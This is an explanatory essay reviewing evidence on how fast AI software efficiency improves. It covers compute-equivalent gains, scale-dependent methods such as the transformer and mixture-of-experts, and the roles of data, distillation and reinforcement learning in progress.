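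The problem affects the 2025 paper less because it estimates the value of compute within single model families. But the paper covers only three families of four models each, and the bias could still affect which developers' models reach the frontier. Whitfill suggests randomly assigning compute or methods in experiments, which would resolve the problem in principle but would be very expensive at frontier scale.

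The fixed-capability method is even less reliable with small samples. In an extreme case from Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treat that as a month of software progress, the yearly rate is 5^12, or about 240 million times. But the compute gap mostly reflects differences between the two companies, not the time between releases.

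Scher's results have a milder form of the same weakness. For one capability level, six models released between February and September 2025 imply a gain of 30,000 times a year. Without that level, his weighted average drops from 57 to about 25 times a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, since their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism.

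Shah and Scher ended up closer than their argument suggested. Shah expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, to fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher thought that quite likely. Shah still thought benchmark-based figures like this overestimate real catch-up.

One reason for his doubt is that developers can tune models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. If this gets worse each year, it looks like software progress. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements and from benchmarks that they don't. Models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 units, about two months of recent progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large. Tuning therefore probably explains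 only a small part of the measured gains. The test cannot rule out that all benchmarks, reported or not, overstate how well models do on real work.

Distillation, which makes small models look more efficient than they are, is harder to correct for. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main estimate, and putting them back lowered the rate only from 6 to 5 times a year. But companies seldom say which models they distilled, and even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

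The data needed to split post-training gains between compute and software hardly exist. The 2024 estimate leaves post-training out by design. Later estimates use benchmark scores that reflect it, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they spent on it. If a company spends far more compute on reinforcement learning and its model improves, a dataset that omits that compute will attribute the gain to software. Reasoning models pose a similar problem because some of their higher scores come from using more compute per question. Both errors overstate the pace of software progress, while excluding post-training understates it, because better post-training methods are software progress too.

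Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that improvements in methods were worth about a fourfold increase in compute each year, which would put compute's share at 54 per cent. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its engineers must then rewrite code to keep them busy. If they raise the share of the chips' speed that a training run achieves from 40 to 60 per cent, they might call that a software gain of 1.5 times. But the extra operations also appear in the run's training compute, so multiplying software gains by compute growth counts the improvement twice. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he is guessing at what Amodei included.

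### Why several times a year is still plausible

Ho accepts most of these criticisms, including Whitfill's, but still thinks that software improves severalfold each year, for three main reasons. The fixed-capability and statistical methods have somewhat different flaws, yet both suggest rapid progress. The rate is also consistent with findings from computer vision and with what Amodei has said. Finally, individual comparisons between models, which need no statistical fit, also suggest rapid progress.

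The agreement between methods deserves only moderate weight because the recent studies share much of their data, including Epoch AI's compute estimates, and leaving out post-training compute would bias several of them in the same direction. Image classification improved by a factor of 1.7 a year in Hernandez and Brown's study and about 2.5 in Epoch AI's, which supports the lower end of "several".

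Direct comparisons between models are more persuasive because anyone can inspect them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. Judging by the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models, matching it by scaling alone would have taken far more compute. Ho calculates that the difference implies software efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year. The true figure would be lower if gpt-oss-20b learned from a larger model, which it may have.

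Byrnes compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of matching it now. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train the model, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes attributes about 6-fold of it to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100-fold for everything else, or 1.9-fold a year. This figure measures catch-up, which should be faster than frontier progress, so it counts against the highest estimates. It also comes from a very small model by current standards, so it would barely reflect improvements that mainly help large models.

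These two cases suggest that software improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which would put compute's share at 50 to 70 per cent. Ho's best guess, a factor of 10 a year, is higher than the cases directly support. It depends on large recent gains from post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. If those gains are real, compute's share would be around 40 per cent for the past two years and higher for the decade before.

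## Do the software gains depend on ever larger training runs?

Software might have improved more slowly over the past decade if training runs hadn't grown several-fold a year, because some new methods help large models far more than small ones. A developer who adopts such a method gains a little at first and then more with every larger run, without inventing anything else. If runs stopped growing, those extra gains would stop too. Estimates of software progress don't account for this possibility, because they treat software and run size as separate trends.

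### Parallel shifts and steeper curves

Whether a gain grows with the run depends on the shapes of the old and new scaling curves. Suppose that a model's error, above the part no model can remove, falls as a power of training compute C. The old method gives an error of a₁/C^β₁ and the new one a₂/C^β₂, where a sets the height of each curve and β its steepness. To match a run of size C with the new method, the old method needs a larger run of size C′:

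a₁/C′^β₁ = a₂/C^β₂

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain G as a function of run size:

G(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/β₁) × C^(β₂/β₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every size, so the old and new methods plot as parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows with C, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

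With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the gain grows as C^0.25. If the new method gives a 5-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, it gives a 50-fold gain at 10^20 and a 500-fold gain at 10^24. For a developer whose runs grow 5-fold a year, the gain would rise by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5, every year after the switch. Comparing each year's models with the old method would therefore show software progress of 50 per cent a year, even though the software had not changed since the switch.

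### Small gains in small models

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold software gain in pre-training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace it to particular inventions. They revised the paper in November 2026, halving their main estimate.

They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a modern model with its older equivalent and measures how much more compute the model then needs. Their transformer had 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as GPT-2. They compared all the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. At that loss, predicting the next piece of text is about as hard as guessing among 200 equally likely options.

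Most of the gains were modest. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) earlier in each layer. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately, gave a factor of 1.67 over its simpler predecessor. Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Adjusting the schedule for how fast the weights change gave less than 5 per cent.

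The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before the transformer, to a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Four improvements made since the first transformer gave a 1.33-fold gain together, compared with 3.55-fold if their separate gains had multiplied. They attribute this to the parts of a system being suited to one another. A modern car with a 1908 engine might drive worse than the 1908 car did, so replacing the engine alone exaggerates how much engines have improved. Multiplying gains from separate papers therefore tends to overestimate software progress.

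These totals also depend on the measuring method. Both 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while single training curves give 5.9 and 2.7. But the combined gain is below 10 either way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' work that the innovations they did not test add less than another factor of 10. At small sizes, the tested and untested innovations together can therefore explain less than a factor of 100 out of the total 22,000.

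### The transformer's growing advantage

They then looked for the rest at larger sizes. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and put equal effort into tuning the learning rates of both. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, an estimate of the error that no model can remove, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes through the best runs above 10^16 FLOP.

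The transformer's line was clearly steeper than the LSTM's. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times at a loss of 4.4. The old and modern transformers had nearly parallel lines, as did models trained with the two optimisers. The improvements made to the transformer since 2017 therefore seem to help about equally at every size, while the transformer itself helps more in larger runs.

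A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute put most of it into larger models. The 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the difference partly to the small models used in the 2020 work. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured in experiments, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. As runs get larger, the waste first shrinks and then grows. It stays below tenfold for most sizes between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP.

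Extending the fitted lines to 2023 run sizes makes the transformer worth 352 times the compute of an LSTM. The Chinchilla recipe contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements with a constant gain contribute about 2.6, for a combined factor of 3,360. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. The first version gave a total about twice as large.

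| Estimate by Gundlach and colleagues | First version, 2025 | Revised version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, smallest models | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| LSTM to transformer, 2023 run sizes | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla recipe, 2023 run sizes | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| All gains, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share of all gains (logarithmic) | 89% | 88% |

Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is 6.5 times the revised total. Better data and better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into pieces for the model) could account for most of the difference. The first version estimated their gains at about 3 and 1.6 times, which would raise the revised total to roughly 16,000 if they multiplied fully. But this agreement is weak evidence because both totals are very uncertain.

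The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest run, with 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The first version of the paper put the 2023 frontier at 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher. That figure follows the trend for notable models in general, and GPT-4 took about 1,500 times more. Small errors in slope become very large when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held a different point of the lines fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

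The first version's extrapolation already looked high for 2017. It put the gain from the transformer at 91 times at that year's run sizes, while the upper end of Ho and colleagues' interval was 46 times. The lower revised estimate fits this earlier evidence better.

A poorly tuned LSTM would also make the transformer's advantage look larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have put little effort into scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by removing dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting that earlier LSTM recipes had recommended. They accept that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or change its slope. Similarly, researchers long thought the older optimiser was much worse for transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap. The transformer's exponent is better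 supported. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.094 in their first version, and an independent study using the same tokeniser found values from 0.092 to 0.106.

Other simplifications could bias the result the other way. The models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, while the transformer's strength is relating words that are far apart. The experiments also used a single dataset, although better data can change the exponents. They measured only prediction error in pre-training.

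The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with run size is good, and Gundlach and colleagues measured that growth directly in small models. The estimate of 352 is much weaker. The true figure could be several times higher or lower without contradicting their measurements.

### Measuring progress against different references

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern design every year with more compute. The design is a transformer with mixture-of-experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each piece of text and that they assume doubles efficiency at any scale. In the figures from the paper's first version, the design's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer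 stays at 2.

Both measurements are correct. Each year an LSTM would need even more compute to keep up, but only because the runs are larger. The developer has found no new method and could not improve on last year's model without more compute. A high rate of progress relative to an old method is therefore weak evidence of how fast researchers are improving the current one.

The main equation that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 cannot separate these cases. It uses the same exponents for every year, so it treats all software progress as parallel shifts. If the field moved to a method with a steeper curve and then scaled up, the equation would attribute much of the resulting gain to the passage of time.

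This also complicates the division of progress between compute and software. In the earlier example, where the gain grows as C^0.25, a fivefold increase in compute raises effective compute 7.5-fold as measured against the old method. The usual calculation credits software with 20 per cent of this progress, although the software stayed the same. The extra compute would have raised effective compute only fivefold without the earlier invention, and the invention would have yielded nothing new that year without the extra compute, so the remaining factor of 1.5 depends on both.

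### What would have happened at fixed compute

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to estimate how much software would have improved without larger training runs. With the actual growth in compute, software efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have improved it 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, or roughly half as often.

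It falls by only half, even though scale-dependent steps account for about 90 per cent of the gains, because a scale-dependent method can still be very useful at a fixed size. Someone who switched from LSTMs to transformers at 10^18 FLOP would have gained a great deal at once, and would have missed only the growth in that advantage as runs became larger.

Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from that one switch. After it, progress at 10^18 FLOP would have been very slow. In the revised figures, improvements with a constant gain together give a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or one doubling in about eight years. Better data would add to this. The 155 is rough, since the first version's discussion gives only a 20-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. It compares this with the 32-fold hardware improvement that a decade of Moore's law would bring, based on the historical doubling of transistors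 on a chip about every two years.

If compute growth stopped and scale-dependence halved the rate of software progress, effective compute would grow at about 21 per cent of its former pace on a log scale, instead of the 42 per cent estimated earlier from the 2014 to 2023 figures.

Forethought points out that the result also depends heavily on how much compute developers have when its growth stops. If developers in 2012 had already had the compute of 2023 and never received more, the same inventions would have produced the full 3,360-fold gain of the revised estimate. A fixed stock of chips therefore still allows large scale-dependent gains if the stock is already large and researchers can still find new methods that suit it. However, the gains from methods they already use would no longer grow automatically.

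### Which advances needed scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted individual advances into two groups. Compute-dependent advances help a lot at high compute but do little, or even harm, at low compute, while compute-independent advances help about equally at both. They estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results, then ran their own tests of most of the advances on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model.

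The estimate of the transformer's gain comes from translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier model for English to French needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a more than 20-fold gain. Comparing a larger transformer with a group of older models suggested a roughly 50-fold gain.

| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
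|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
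| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | Independent | 1× (but faster training) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent advances that Sanderson and colleagues tested hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one. This fits the idea that such advances need scale to help, though neither produced a gain at any size the team had the budget to test. The gains from supposedly compute-independent advances shrank by nearly half when the model doubled in size, so they did depend on scale in this experiment. If that decline continued, these gains would be small in large models, so their contribution to frontier models is uncertain.

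These experiments were short as well as small. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, while full training of the standard GPT-2 model takes about 600,000. Some methods mainly speed up the early part of training, and a short run would exaggerate their value.

Josephson's essay about the work, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), attributes perhaps 99 per cent of historical compute-equivalent gains to compute-dependent advances. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the table give a share of 86 to 89 per cent. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 per cent, but the match is weak evidence because Sanderson and colleagues chose which advances to include and classified several by argument, and because multiplying the separate gains ignores their overlap.

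They noticed that the compute-dependent advances all change the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, but warned that this could be a coincidence. Mixture-of-experts fits the pattern poorly because it usually replaces a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers.

Josephson concludes that a software-only explosion would be harder to achieve if researchers need large runs to find and confirm the best ideas. Tom Davidson objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that software progress has not slowed even though fewer and fewer experiments approach frontier scale. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues' results support part of both positions. The transformer was about 8 times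 better than the LSTM even in tiny models, so researchers could notice its advantage without a huge run. An invention that performed worse than the old method at small sizes would be much harder to find.

### Does mixture-of-experts depend on scale?

Mixture-of-experts is the most important recent test because many large models now use it. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every piece of text passes through every feed-forward layer in full. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per piece of text.

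Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as constant and at most a factor of 2, based on a handful of earlier comparisons. Studies designed to measure how the gain scales give much larger figures. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments and fitted a scaling law that includes the size of the experts (*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, 2024). With the best settings at each size, a dense transformer would need 20 times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts run of 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times to match one of 10^25 FLOP.

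That contradicted an influential 2022 study, in which the advantage disappeared as models grew. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier result to two choices. The study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens of text, which was too little for the larger models, and it kept all experts the same size. With enough text and smaller experts, they found that mixture-of-experts keeps its advantage at every size they considered. So whether a gain appears to grow or shrink with scale can depend on how carefully researchers adapt the rest of the model and its training, as it may for the LSTM.

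Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and also found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of just over 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used about 7 times as much compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but its growth with compute is still inferred from the fitted law.

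These studies disagree about the size of the gain. Krajewski and colleagues put it at 20-fold for a run of 10^20 FLOP, while Tian and colleagues put it at 7-fold for a run 100 times larger, so at least one fit must be well off for the designs in common use. Tian and colleagues' figure is more credible because it was tested at full size. Krajewski and colleagues' upper figure is also for a run more than 100,000 times larger than any they trained.

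Their estimates also imply that the gain grows very slowly. A rise from 20 to 40 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06 in G(C), so if compute grew 5-fold a year, the advantage would rise by about 10 per cent a year. Most of the benefit would arrive as soon as a developer adopted the method. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and not its exponents. The gain would then be a nearly parallel shift.

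If we count Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share of their total rises from 88 to about 97 per cent. But this share exaggerates the dependence on larger runs, because it ignores how steeply each gain rises with scale. A sevenfold gain that grows by a few per cent a year would be almost as large if compute stopped growing.

### Two readings for a world with fixed compute

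All this evidence concerns prediction error in pre-training. Nobody has published a comparable curve of gain against compute for post-training, where much recent progress has come from. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend strongly on scale, because developers can only reward a model for succeeding at tasks it sometimes gets right, and small models improve much less from this training before they level off. But Forethought calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that a clean experiment would be hard to design, because the result also depends on all the earlier training. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones.

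Forethought draws two opposite conclusions about what would happen if compute stopped growing and most important software gains, in pre-training and afterwards, depended on scale. The first is that software would progress more slowly than most estimates imply, because part of the measured progress came from larger runs. Without them, the past rate at fixed compute was about half as fast, and a single invention accounts for most of the difference. If the future resembles the past, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would start from this lower rate, which would make a software-only explosion less likely.

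The second conclusion is that progress at fixed compute could be much faster than the past suggests. If each range of run sizes makes new methods worthwhile, researchers working with very large runs could choose from methods that didn't help at smaller scales. For example, Forethought suggests that if a software-only explosion began when runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10^27. As analogies, Forethought compares the human brain to an enlarged primate brain that can do things no other primate can, and notes that organising 10,000 people well probably offers greater gains than organising 10. Methods with large gains are also easier to recognise, because even a clumsy first version beats a well-tuned older method.

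The first conclusion rests on very little data, since two steps produced almost all of the scale-dependent gain and only one of them was a new design. The second is mainly a reason to widen the range of forecasts. It doesn't show that large gains exist at greater scales, and the experiments with small models could not have detected such gains.

The two conclusions may also apply at different times. Forethought describes a pool of methods suited to each run size, which researchers explore gradually as more of them get enough compute for runs of that size. If compute stopped growing soon after a rapid scale-up, the pool for the largest runs would be mostly unexplored, and AI researchers could make quick progress by searching it. As they used it up, progress would slow towards the rate the first conclusion predicts, because no larger runs would open a new pool.

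## How much of the gain is better data or post-training rather than better algorithms?

The prospects for software-only progress depend partly on whether past software gains came from better algorithms, better data or post-training. Researchers can invent algorithms without outside input, but developers got much of their best training data from people, who produce it slowly.

### The case that data did most of the work

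Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that forecasters should count data as a source of progress alongside compute and algorithms. He thinks a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data, and he sees few algorithmic changes that had a large effect apart from the recent move to reinforcement learning. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much later model from Alibaba. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of synthetic maths problems, programs and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tasks. Llama 2 is probably better on topics that benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

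In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this the best argument he knows for the importance of data. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software improves 10-fold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, but the designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho isn't convinced that data explains the rest, because some studies found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. The 2024 regression he co-wrote fits Millidge's view, since most of the gain it found came through data, but the estimated share from data was unstable.

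Millidge relied on his experience in the field and offered no measurements. He suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute to see which change matters more.

### Old recipes and new text

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described such an experiment in *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, his August 2026 debate with Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. He and Jerry Han, a college student, had the results in September. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published open recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. OpenWebText, the corpus from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, is a far larger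 selection from crawls of the whole web, with much more sophisticated filtering.

Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Because prediction errors on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
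|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× (1.57^6) | 1.57× |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains. The recipe's 3.7-fold gain is of the same order as the small constant gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured among transformers.

Multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but changing both together gave only about 15, so the product is not a good estimate of total software progress. Patel and Han nevertheless call the gains mostly independent, because a model that adds one effect for each recipe and one for each corpus explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. Both findings can hold if scores don't rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

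With training compute growing 5-fold a year, a joint software gain of 1.57-fold a year would put compute's share of progress at 78 per cent. That share is too high for AI progress as a whole, because the experiment leaves out post-training, synthetic data, text written by paid experts, and any method that helps only in large runs. The experiment's largest run used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute.

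Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models. A small model can hold little, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large model has room for ordinary text too, and strict filtering can leave so little data that it has to train on the same text dozens of times. They also think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible. Larger runs can fail in many ways, such as unstable training or running out of memory, and much of the work on mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and normalisation removed obstacles of this kind. A method that lets a developer use 100 times as much compute may show almost no gain at a size where the old method still works.

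The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a corpus that mixes 22 sources including medical papers, code and court opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks use ordinary web English, so the gap probably reflects the test more than the corpus. A coding benchmark might have ranked the corpora quite differently. Patel and Han could also do only limited tuning of each recipe, and they think the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

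The experiment is good evidence that better selection of web text gave large gains in small models, but weak evidence about the split at the frontier. A comment in the discussion of *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, an online essay, points out that the results of Gundlach and colleagues leave only a small factor for data to explain. But they measured prediction error, while Millidge's argument is about performance on tasks people care about. Text chosen to teach those tasks could greatly improve performance on them while hardly changing how well a model predicts an average web page.

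### Compute borrowed from larger models

Part of the measured gain from data comes from compute used to train another model. Ho notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. A dataset that records only DistilBERT's compute would show a software gain of more than thirty-fold, even though training both models took 3 per cent more compute than training BERT alone.

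Distillation saves compute for companies that are catching up. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of leading models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this with its models. The leading developer can distill only from its own larger models. In a software-only explosion, distillation would therefore mainly let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

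Synthetic data can do more than copy an existing model when a computer can check the answers. An AI system can generate many maths problems and attempted solutions, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass the check. The next model trains on examples better than the current model's average output. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The method works best in mathematics and coding.

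This kind of data also takes compute, because a model has to write it. According to Transformer, some guess that AI companies use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. If that is right, part of the apparent gain from better data comes from moving compute from final training runs to preparing for them.

### What post-training added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure gains after pre-training. It covers published results for 14 techniques and estimates the compute-equivalent gain of each where the data allowed. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least 20-fold.

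| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10× on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |
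| InstructGPT (learning from human examples and preferences) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques gave more than a 5-fold gain, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. But the gains were narrow, as the row for InstructGPT shows, whereas more pre-training helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues had low confidence in each estimate and did not know how the gains would combine. They also did not determine how the gains change with training compute, although they noted that many of the techniques work only in sufficiently large models.

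Reasoning training had broader effects. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built it on. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to earlier GPT models' scores against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to about 10 times the compute, with estimates from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used to train the underlying model.

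A tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth in training compute at 5-fold a year. Ho and Berg separated the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, running the later model with and without its "extended thinking" mode. Training and longer thinking each contributed roughly half of the gain, or about 3-fold each if the total is tenfold. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so about half of the gain came from using more compute on each question. A company whose AI researchers all think at this length can run fewer of them on the same chips.

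The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that GPT-4o was the base for o1, neither of which the companies have confirmed. Ho and Berg's curve also leaves out other software improvements between the models. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The weak cases included writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken, while competition maths improved greatly. We would expect this pattern if reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer.

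Reinforcement learning is an advance in both data and algorithms. It needs a procedure for updating the model and a supply of tasks with checkable outcomes, which developers call environments, and a model cannot learn much from the procedure without them. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts expert data and distillation in one category and reinforcement learning in another, for changes that "efficiency" does not really describe. That seems sensible, because GPT-4o could not have matched o1 on some tasks with any realistic amount of pre-training, so a figure for equivalent compute is only partly meaningful.

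### Does reinforcement learning depend on scale?

Developers had no reliable scaling laws for reinforcement learning when they began to spend heavily on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. They trained language models on maths problems with checkable answers and tracked R, the share of held-out problems that a model solved, as compute C increased. The results fitted this curve:

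R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is a ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B were 1, ten times C_mid would give 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase would add only 8 points. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, extra compute therefore eventually stops helping, whereas extra compute for pre-training keeps helping across its usual range.

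Methods differed in the highest performance they could reach, however much compute they used. In one test, computing the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised this ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of compute would have taken the old version to 0.61, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite at that level and modest or zero at lower ones. Some methods also looked better in small runs but did worse in large ones. Limiting the model to shorter answers, for instance, sped up its early progress but lowered its ceiling.

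This is the same kind of scale-dependence as in pre-training, but Khatri and colleagues also found a way around part of it. The curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can therefore often compare two methods without completing the full runs, which would help automated researchers who are short of chips.

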